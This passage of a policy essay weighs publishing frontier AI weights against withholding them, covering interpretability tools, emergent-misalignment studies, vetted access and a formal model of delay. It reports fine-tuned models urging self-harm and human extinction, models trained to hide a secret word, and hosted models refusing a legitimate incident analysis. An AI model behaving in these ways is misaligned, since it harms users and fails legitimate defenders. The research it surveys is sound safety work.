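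The best objection to the exemption is that it covered models of any ability, although BIS had judged only that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks. If a company had published a model that could do the work of a whole research team, China would have received exactly what the rule was meant to deny it, and every weaker secret model would have lost its protection too. One could argue that a licence system aimed at states was the wrong tool for preventing harms that depend on criminals. But the states that BIS feared are among the few recipients with enough chips to exploit the weights for AI research, so in that area the exemption defeated the rule's own purpose.

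BIS could have closed most of the gap with its own moving threshold, by requiring a licence to publish any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and was stronger than every model already public. Developers could still have published weaker models without a licence, and each licensed release would have raised the threshold. Such a rule would not bind Moonshot or other foreign publishers, but it would matter most when an American company is ahead of everyone abroad, because no foreign release could then supply the same ability.

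## Safety research on published weights: interpretability and emergent misalignment

A rule against publishing the weights of models that can do AI research could also hinder AI safety researchers, who can study published weights but not secretly stolen ones. Two areas of safety research have produced useful results using published weights, mostly from models far too weak to do AI research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and researchers studying emergent misalignment try to explain why a model trained to do one bad thing sometimes starts behaving badly in general.

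### Gemma Scope

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "directions". Many of these directions match recognisable ideas, such as sarcasm or fraudulent emails.

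Let *x* be the activations, *f* the strengths of the dictionary entries, and *x̂* the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds from *f*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in *f*).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them.

In August 2024 Google DeepMind published a large set of these autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million directions in total (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). It covers every layer of the models with about 2 and 9 billion weights and a few layers of the 27-billion model. Training took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Chips for that much arithmetic would cost around $90,000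 at $2 an hour, but storing the data would cost about $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Lieberum and colleagues explain that such costs limited research outside industry, and that outsiders could hardly build on the autoencoders that companies had trained for their closed models.

An autoencoder is of little use without the model it was trained on, because researchers have to run the model and read its activations. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, they also have to strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which is called steering. They can't do either through an ordinary hosted service, which returns only text.

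Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the tools to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and to the versions tuned for chat. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

### What researchers found with the tools

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to study why models invent facts. They found one direction that was active when Gemma 2 recognised a film, song, city or basketball player, and another that was active when it did not. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question about made-up people and things, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent details about a nonexistent player. This points to a cause of hallucination that people could monitor or adjust.

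There is weaker evidence that interpretability can reveal what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They made ten attempts to recover each word. Using an autoencoder, they found the word at least once for 35% of the copies with one guess per attempt, and for 55% with five. Another language model, given only the hints and one guess per attempt, found the word at least once for 95%. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that is actively hiding a goal, but they did not test such a model.

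Both teams included two of the Google DeepMind researchers who built Gemma Scope, so neither result shows what outsiders can do on their own. The work on emergent misalignment is better evidence of that.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on thousands of programming tasks answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

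Betley's team found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model, by training it through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so they did not need its weights. They also found a strong effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. The well-known misalignment rate of about 20% comes from eight questions the team picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions it had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

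OpenAI researchers were the first to find a likely mechanism for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the model's activations and compared them before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One direction, which they called "toxic persona", became more active. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. They also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and is not available to the public. Researchers outside OpenAI could not check this work on the same model.

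### The same effect in small open models

Researchers could check the idea on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples for each subject. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model score the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

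Vetter and colleagues used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, and similar tools for Llama and Qwen, to find directions much like OpenAI's toxic persona. Strengthening one of these directions in an otherwise well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Weakening a different direction in misaligned copies of Gemma 2 9B cut the rate to about 1%. Fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on examples that a language model wrote from the same pages did. OpenAI's work had only hinted at this limit.

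In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), working at a university in Lahore, trained three versions of a model with only 3 billion weights, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The versions had misalignment rates of 27%, 35% and 27%. The researchers then replaced the output of five attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, with the original model's output. On a separate set of nine questions, this cut the misalignment rate from 51% to 13% for the financial version and from 42% to 11% for the sports version, but only from 39% to 23% for the medical version. Nine questions is a small test, but the result suggests that different kinds of bad training work partly through the same components.

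Other studies found much less emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the rate was well below 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

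Domingues and colleagues tried to make such results comparable by training eight open models on the same 13 harmful datasets and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave badly in quite different ways. Published weights helped because anyone could repeat the measurements on the same models with different questions.

### Which steps needed the weights

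| Step | Possible through a hosted service? |
|---|---|
| Train the model on a narrow bad task | Yes, if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Question it and score the answers | Yes |
| Save copies at intervals during training | Not through OpenAI's service, according to Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Find the directions or heads behind the behaviour | No |
| Steer the model, or replace parts of it | No |
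| Repeat the experiment on the same version years later | Only if the developer still offers it |

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping the training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. For GPT-4o, the service only let them train more gently from the start. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment, but they could not see when it began.

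A hosted service could offer more than this, because the developer chooses most of the limits. Google DeepMind's demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, for example, runs on a website where visitors can explore a model's directions without downloading anything.

### Whether the strongest models are needed

Gemma 3 27B, the largest model that Gemma Scope 2 covers, has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3 and is far below the research thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. Google published Gemma's weights but not those of its strongest Gemini models. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, a developer can support safety research without publishing the weights of a model that can do AI research.

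Results from small models can be misleading, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. A group limited to models that fit on one chip might have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12 models, which helps explain why research on small models has moved towards bad advice.

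This is evidence for publishing large models, though not necessarily the strongest ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B came out in 2025, and by the time of the study companies were selling access to stronger models. Casper and colleagues make a better case for publishing models near the frontier. They cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a reasoning model while it was still close to the best.

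Large models are also harder to study. Renting enough chips to run K3 would cost about $1,000 a day, which a funded group could afford for a few weeks. Building an equivalent of Gemma Scope for K3 would cost far more, so a developer that published only the weights would leave out much of what interpretability researchers need.

### AI agents working on a safety problem

A model that can do AI research could also do safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

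(result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents that did the research in this experiment were copies of a closed model. They experimented on small open models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 and 4 billion weights. The published weights made the experiment easy for others to repeat, and Anthropic's team also released its code and data. This matters for the equivalence claim because nobody had to publish a model that could do the research.

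The results also show that methods developed on small models may not work on stronger ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out enough of the model's knowledge, and observed that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Only people with access to a strong model can test whether a method works on it.

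Publishing a model that can do AI research would let outside safety groups use it without depending on Anthropic's prices or permission. It would also give the model to everyone trying to build stronger ones. As an invented example, if safety work produces 3 units of research output and other AI research produces 97, a published model that triples both would raise them to 9 and 291. Safety's share would stay the same, but anything that takes calendar time, such as writing laws, would have to keep up with a field moving three times as fast.

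### Deep access without publication

A developer could instead let approved researchers study its strongest model on the developer's machines. They would submit code that reads activations, steers the model or fine-tunes a copy, and would receive the results but not the weights. The developer could log everything and withdraw access after misconduct.

Developers should keep the weights on their own machines, because LLaMA leaked after Meta sent its weights to vetted researchers. If each researcher could take out at most one gigabyte of results a day, one researcher would need over four years to copy a model the size of K3. Researchers could still build autoencoders under this limit, as long as the petabytes of activations stayed on the developer's machines.

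Critics can object that a developer would then choose its own examiners. It could turn away people likely to embarrass it, forbid some experiments or delay publication. OpenAI, for example, set the terms of METR's review of gpt-oss. A programme with a few dozen places might also miss researchers its staff have never heard of, whereas two researchers in Lahore could start work on Qwen without asking anyone. Casper and colleagues regard this freedom from central control as key to the benefits of open weights.

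A public body could answer part of the objection by choosing the researchers, guaranteeing their right to publish and keeping old versions of the models available so that experiments can be repeated. But it could not admit everyone, and each additional user would give an intruder one more account to attack.

| | Publication | Vetted access | Secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do safety research on the model | Anyone with the hardware | Approved researchers | The developer's staff and the thief's |
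| Can they study and change its internals? | Yes | As far as the developer allows | Yes |
| Can others check the findings? | Yes, on the same file | Only other approved researchers | No |
| Who else can use the weights | Everyone | Nobody, if security holds | The thief |

A state that steals a model has no reason to share it with safety researchers, and publishing what its own staff learned could reveal the theft. The state might still make its copy safer for its own use.

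Publication therefore has a benefit that theft lacks, but how large it is depends on which models outsiders can already study. Once K3 was public, another open model of similar ability added little for safety researchers, just as it added little for criminals. Researchers would learn much more from a model far ahead of every public one, but publishing it would also give states and rival companies the greatest gain in AI research. Giving vetted researchers access to such a model without handing over its weights could provide much of the scientific benefit.

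## A formal model of withholding and releasing weights

Keeping a model's weights private usually only delays a determined rival from getting its abilities, because the rival may steal the weights, distil the model, build its own or download someone else's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay mathematically and works out whom it affects most. The delay bears on the equivalence claim because theft and publication differ in both who gets the weights and when.

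### The groups and the four policies

In the model, a developer already has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Three groups might use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds it. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and use whatever is public and cheap. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain software and protect systems.

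| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its servers or by approval |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model at once and publishes the weights after a set time |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes immediately, with refusals and other safeguards built in |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes immediately, with few safeguards |

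Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from published weights. In the baseline, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less useful to defenders. The 62% looks optimistic because opportunists can use altered copies that others share instead of removing the safeguards themselves, and Casper counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face.

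### How much waiting costs each side

Each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. If λ is 0.95, the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−0.95*t*), which is 39% after one year. The rates of independent routes add up, so an adversary's λ is the sum of its rates for theft, distillation, its own development, foreign releases and any other route.

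Access today is worth more than access later. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year, a day of access a year from now counts for about 70% of a day of access today. The expected value of a group's access when the developer withholds the model is the discounted sum, over all future times, of the chance that the group has a substitute by then:

*A* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1/ρ − 1/(ρ + λ) = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), with *t* running from zero to infinity.

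The term 1/ρ is the value of having the model from the first day, and 1/(ρ + λ) is the value the group loses by waiting. Both are measured in years of access at today's value.

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so *A* is 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would raise *A* to 1/0.35, or 2.86, for both groups. Withholding therefore lowers *A* by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which means it hinders defenders more than the adversaries it targets. This happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, whatever the discount rate.

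A second measure is how much release adds within a year. Without release, a group has a substitute by the end of the year with probability 1 − e^(−λ). Release raises that probability to 1. If the model is worth *q* to the group, the expected gain is *q* × e^(−λ), which is 0.39*q* for adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders. In the baseline, the model is worth somewhat more to adversaries (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (*q* = 0.95), but defenders still gain more from release (0.47) than adversaries do (0.43).

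Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. Some other rates reverse the result. In one of the paper's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2 a year), and release adds almost four times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

Defenders have had to wait in at least one real case. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading models through their developers' servers. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case shows that controlled access can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency. But GLM-5.2, an older open model, was an adequate substitute, so the case is weak evidence for publishing a stronger one.

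### Closing the theft route

Commey gives a combined rate of 0.95 a year for all of an adversary's routes. Suppose, for illustration, that theft accounts for 0.40 of this and the other routes for 0.55. The chance of a theft within a year is then 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%, and theft is the first route to succeed in 42% of cases. A theft rate of 0.40 is plausible, since six attempts a year, each with the 5% chance of success that Dean's standard allows, would give a rate of about 0.31.

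If the developer could stop theft completely, the adversary's rate would fall to 0.55:

| | Yearly rate | Average wait | *A* if the developer withholds | One-year gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, theft possible | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 0.39*q* |
| Defender | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 0.50*q* |
| Adversary, theft stopped | 0.55 | 1.82 years | 1.75 | 0.58*q* |
| Anyone, after immediate release | – | None | 2.86 | – |

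Stopping theft puts the adversary behind the defenders, so withholding delays the people it is meant to delay. Partial improvements in security help in proportion. If better security halved the theft rate, the adversary's total would be 0.75 and *A* would be 1.95, leaving the adversary still slightly ahead of the defenders.

Security can delay theft, but for a sophisticated adversary, publishing the weights is equivalent to a theft that succeeds on the first day. Publication and theft have similar effects for this adversary only if the developer's security is so weak, or substitutes are so common, that it would hardly have had to wait.

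The last column implies that the better a developer guards its weights, the more it gives adversaries by publishing them. Awkwardly, a developer with poor security can truthfully say that its release adds little, because adversaries would soon have stolen the model anyway.

In Commey's account of how adversaries choose their effort, the rate at which they obtain a model also rises with its value. A model that can do AI research would be among the most valuable targets, so a rate measured for ordinary models would probably be too low for it.

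### Which policy does best

To rank the policies, Commey adds up their benefits and harms:

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) (*b* − *H*) d*t* − *I*.

*b* is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy, competition and local control. *H* is the yearly harm, and *I* is a one-time expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. One part of *H* is opportunistic misuse, and the other depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The model gives defenders extra credit for their numbers, because different maintainers look after different software.

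The first column of results below is Commey's baseline. The second is the result of the same formulas for the invented case in which the developer stops theft. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Adversary rate 0.95 | Adversary rate 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | −0.99 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | −1.28 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | −1.96 |

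Better security improves the two policies that withhold the weights for a time and has no effect on the two that publish them immediately. It does not change how the policies rank. Controlled access would rank above safeguarded release only if the adversary's total rate fell below about 0.34 per year, which means an average wait of about three years. In the illustration, security alone can't lower the rate that far, because the other routes already add up to 0.55.

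The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

A single baseline shows little about which policy is best, so Commey varied 13 inputs and compared the policies at 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages would be probabilities only if every combination were equally likely to be true.

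The results also depend on how widely the inputs vary. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of settings when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. With wide ranges, safeguarded release still wins slightly more often, at 33.4%. Some inputs matter more than the speed of substitution. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the time in the quarter of settings with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness rise. Someone who already believes that openness brings large benefits, or that it allows a lot of opportunistic misuse, can therefore choose inputs that produce the matching answer.

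Commey also treats each group's routes to a substitute as independent, although a foreign open release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. This exaggerates the time during which only adversaries have a substitute, and so makes withholding look a little worse than it should. Even if defenders got all their substitutes from releases that adversaries received at the same moment, the value of controlled access would rise only to about −1.35. The ranking reflects the public's interests. A company that earns its money from subscriptions may prefer controlled access, and one that wants its model to become a standard may prefer release, whatever the effect on everyone else.

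### What a head start for defenders requires

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversary's rate. The baseline μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 70%, or 78% if the developer stops theft. A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and adversaries fast (4), a one-year window works only 11% of the time, and even a permanent one would not help much.

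*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar recommendation by a different method. It models a contest over individual software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch. Because the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides the same model at the same time can leave the defender worse off. Giving defenders early access restores their lead. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

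The two models disagree about immediate release. In Commey's model, defenders can come out ahead after it because they get a bonus for being numerous and working on different software. The size of that bonus is an assumption. With it, safeguarded release ranks above controlled access in the baseline. Without it, the order reverses, with controlled access scoring −1.55 and safeguarded release −1.84.

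### A state that already has a substitute

Suppose a hostile state already has a model as good as the one the developer is withholding. Withholding then takes nothing from the state, but it still deprives defenders. In Commey's formula, safeguarded release beats controlled access if

Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > ρ × Δ*I*,

where Δ*b* is the extra yearly benefit, Δ*h* the harm that defenders prevent with the model, Δ*m* the extra opportunistic misuse and Δ*I* the extra one-time loss. In the baseline, Δ*b* is 0.26, Δ*m* is 0.21, and ρ × Δ*I* is 0.13. Defenders then need to prevent only 0.08 of harm a year, and the model's harm formula credits them with more than four times that.

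The argument is sound within its limits, and it is a good reason not to justify secrecy by citing a state that already has the capability. It also applies if the state got the capability by stealing the developer's weights. A developer that discovers such a theft has less reason to keep the model from everyone else, though criminals who could not have stolen it are still a reason to withhold it.

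Commey treats an adequate substitute as something a group either has or lacks. That is reasonable for a tool that finds a certain kind of flaw, but a research model that is 80% as good as the leader's is a poorer substitute, because its owner will use it to build the next model.

### Marginal risk and publication's effect on attack and defence

These calculations are based on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing it. An assessor should identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined left out part of this analysis.

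They judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged that open models added considerable risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because such images were much harder to make with existing tools. The finding on software is now out of date, as Kimi K3's performance against simulated networks shows, but their method still works. They acknowledged that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. Commey supplies one, and replaces a single marginal risk with a separate figure for each group and each date.

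*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which events would trigger a new assessment, because a comparison made on release day goes out of date.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked a similar question about publishing AI research in general. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders more if a good fix exists and spreads easily. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In Commey's terms, they have a low λ and a high *q*. In AI research, this describes states with large data centres but no leading laboratory, which gained most from Kimi K3.

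Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. They would leave out of the decision the common argument among researchers that a publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Commey, by contrast, counts other developers' releases in λ, and this difference changes the numbers.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that other developers' releases supply 0.20 of the adversary's rate of 0.95 and 0.50 of the defender's rate of 0.70. If the whole field stopped publishing, the rates would fall to 0.75 and 0.20. One developer's release would then add 0.47*q* to adversaries within a year, up from 0.39*q*, and 0.82*q* to defenders, up from 0.50*q*. Considering the whole field makes every release look more important, but it doesn't automatically favour secrecy, because defenders may rely on open models more than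 adversaries do.

The right approach depends on who is deciding. A government writing rules for all its developers should ask the field-wide question. A single company can't stop a foreign competitor from publishing, and it would misjudge the effect of its own release if it ignored weights that are already public. Counting releases that are only expected is risky, because every developer could then justify its own release by citing the others.

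### What changes for AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing software flaws often helps defence because people can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute the patch. They contrast this with nuclear engineering, where a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but not a better shelter. Commey's model suits hacking because software flaws can usually be patched quickly, completely and widely. AI research has no equivalent of a patch, and it differs from hacking in three other ways.

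In Commey's model, a month of access is worth the same whenever it comes, apart from discounting, so a group that gets the weights three months late loses about 8% of the value of immediate access. But research ability may compound. Chan and colleagues use central estimates in which, once AI does all the research, the quality of AI software doubles in 4.5 months and each further doubling takes 76% as long as the last. On those figures, if a leader starts three months before an equally equipped rival, its software is about 1.5 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts. It is 2.5 times as good a year after the leader's start, and more than ten times as good after 17 months.

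Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If so, Commey's formula understates the value of good security to the leader, and the value of a theft or release to a rival that would otherwise have had to wait.

The compounding may not happen. It requires returns to research effort above 1, and for two of the three subfields that Chan and colleagues cite, the plausible range extends below 1. Ord shows that progress cannot accelerate towards infinity unless the time needed to build each generation shrinks towards zero, and large training runs can now take three months or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that work only people can do may slow research. If progress fades for any of these reasons,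 the simple treatment of delay is about right.

**Defenders.** In hacking, a defender is someone who repairs software. In AI research, defenders could include safety researchers, government testers and rival laboratories, and they don't all defend against the same thing. A rival laboratory that keeps up with the leader helps prevent one state from gaining a lasting lead, but it makes things worse if the danger is that AI progress is too fast. To model accidents, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest replacing the attacker with a careless user. The main defence is then to fix the technology before publication.

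Commey and Landolt et al. both measure strategic harm by the capability gap between adversaries and defenders. If a release makes both equally more capable, the gap stays the same and the model adds no extra harm. A general speed-up, which is the main argument against publishing Agent-2 in the *AI 2027* scenario, therefore counts as harm only if the analyst includes it in the one-time loss.

Changing the baseline to look more like AI research shows how much rests on such choices. Few opportunists own the chips to do AI research, so their misuse might be close to zero. There may also be no bonus for large numbers of defenders. Commey's formulas then give:

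| Change to the baseline | Controlled access | Safeguarded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.46 | −1.11 |
| No opportunistic misuse | −1.39 | −0.44 |
| No bonus for many defenders | −1.55 | −1.84 |
| Both changes | −1.48 | −1.17 |

With both changes, release still ranks above controlled access. But the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights is only 0.38 in these figures, and controlled access ranks higher if that loss exceeds about 0.70. For a research-capable model, the loss would have to include a runaway system, a permanent military advantage and the harm from moving too fast. Commey takes the social value of catastrophes as an input, so for AI research the ranking mostly reflects what the analyst assumed about catastrophe.

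### Which inputs people could measure

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured. Some of them could feasibly be measured for hacking. Companies that give defenders early access could record how long each defender takes to ship a working patch, and how much of the software in use the patches cover. Developers could publish how often their hosted models refuse legitimate security work, and how long it takes to get an exception. Records of each release could include the dates of its announcement, first hosted use and publication, and when particular groups became able to run it.

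The adversary's side of the model is harder to estimate. States hide their thefts, and the lag of open models behind closed ones measures when a substitute exists, not when a given group can use it. A developer could still estimate the theft rate for its own weights by paying skilled attackers to try to steal them, which would show how much delay better security could add.

A test such as Jaffe and Sherburn's, applied to AI research, could measure how useful the weights are to groups with different numbers of chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would improve estimates of whether research compounds, and therefore of how much a few months' delay is worth.

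Commey proposes that, before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer write down which groups the release would affect, how likely each is to have a substitute by a stated date, and what would reopen the decision. Triggers for reopening it include new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs and a failure to deploy promised defences.
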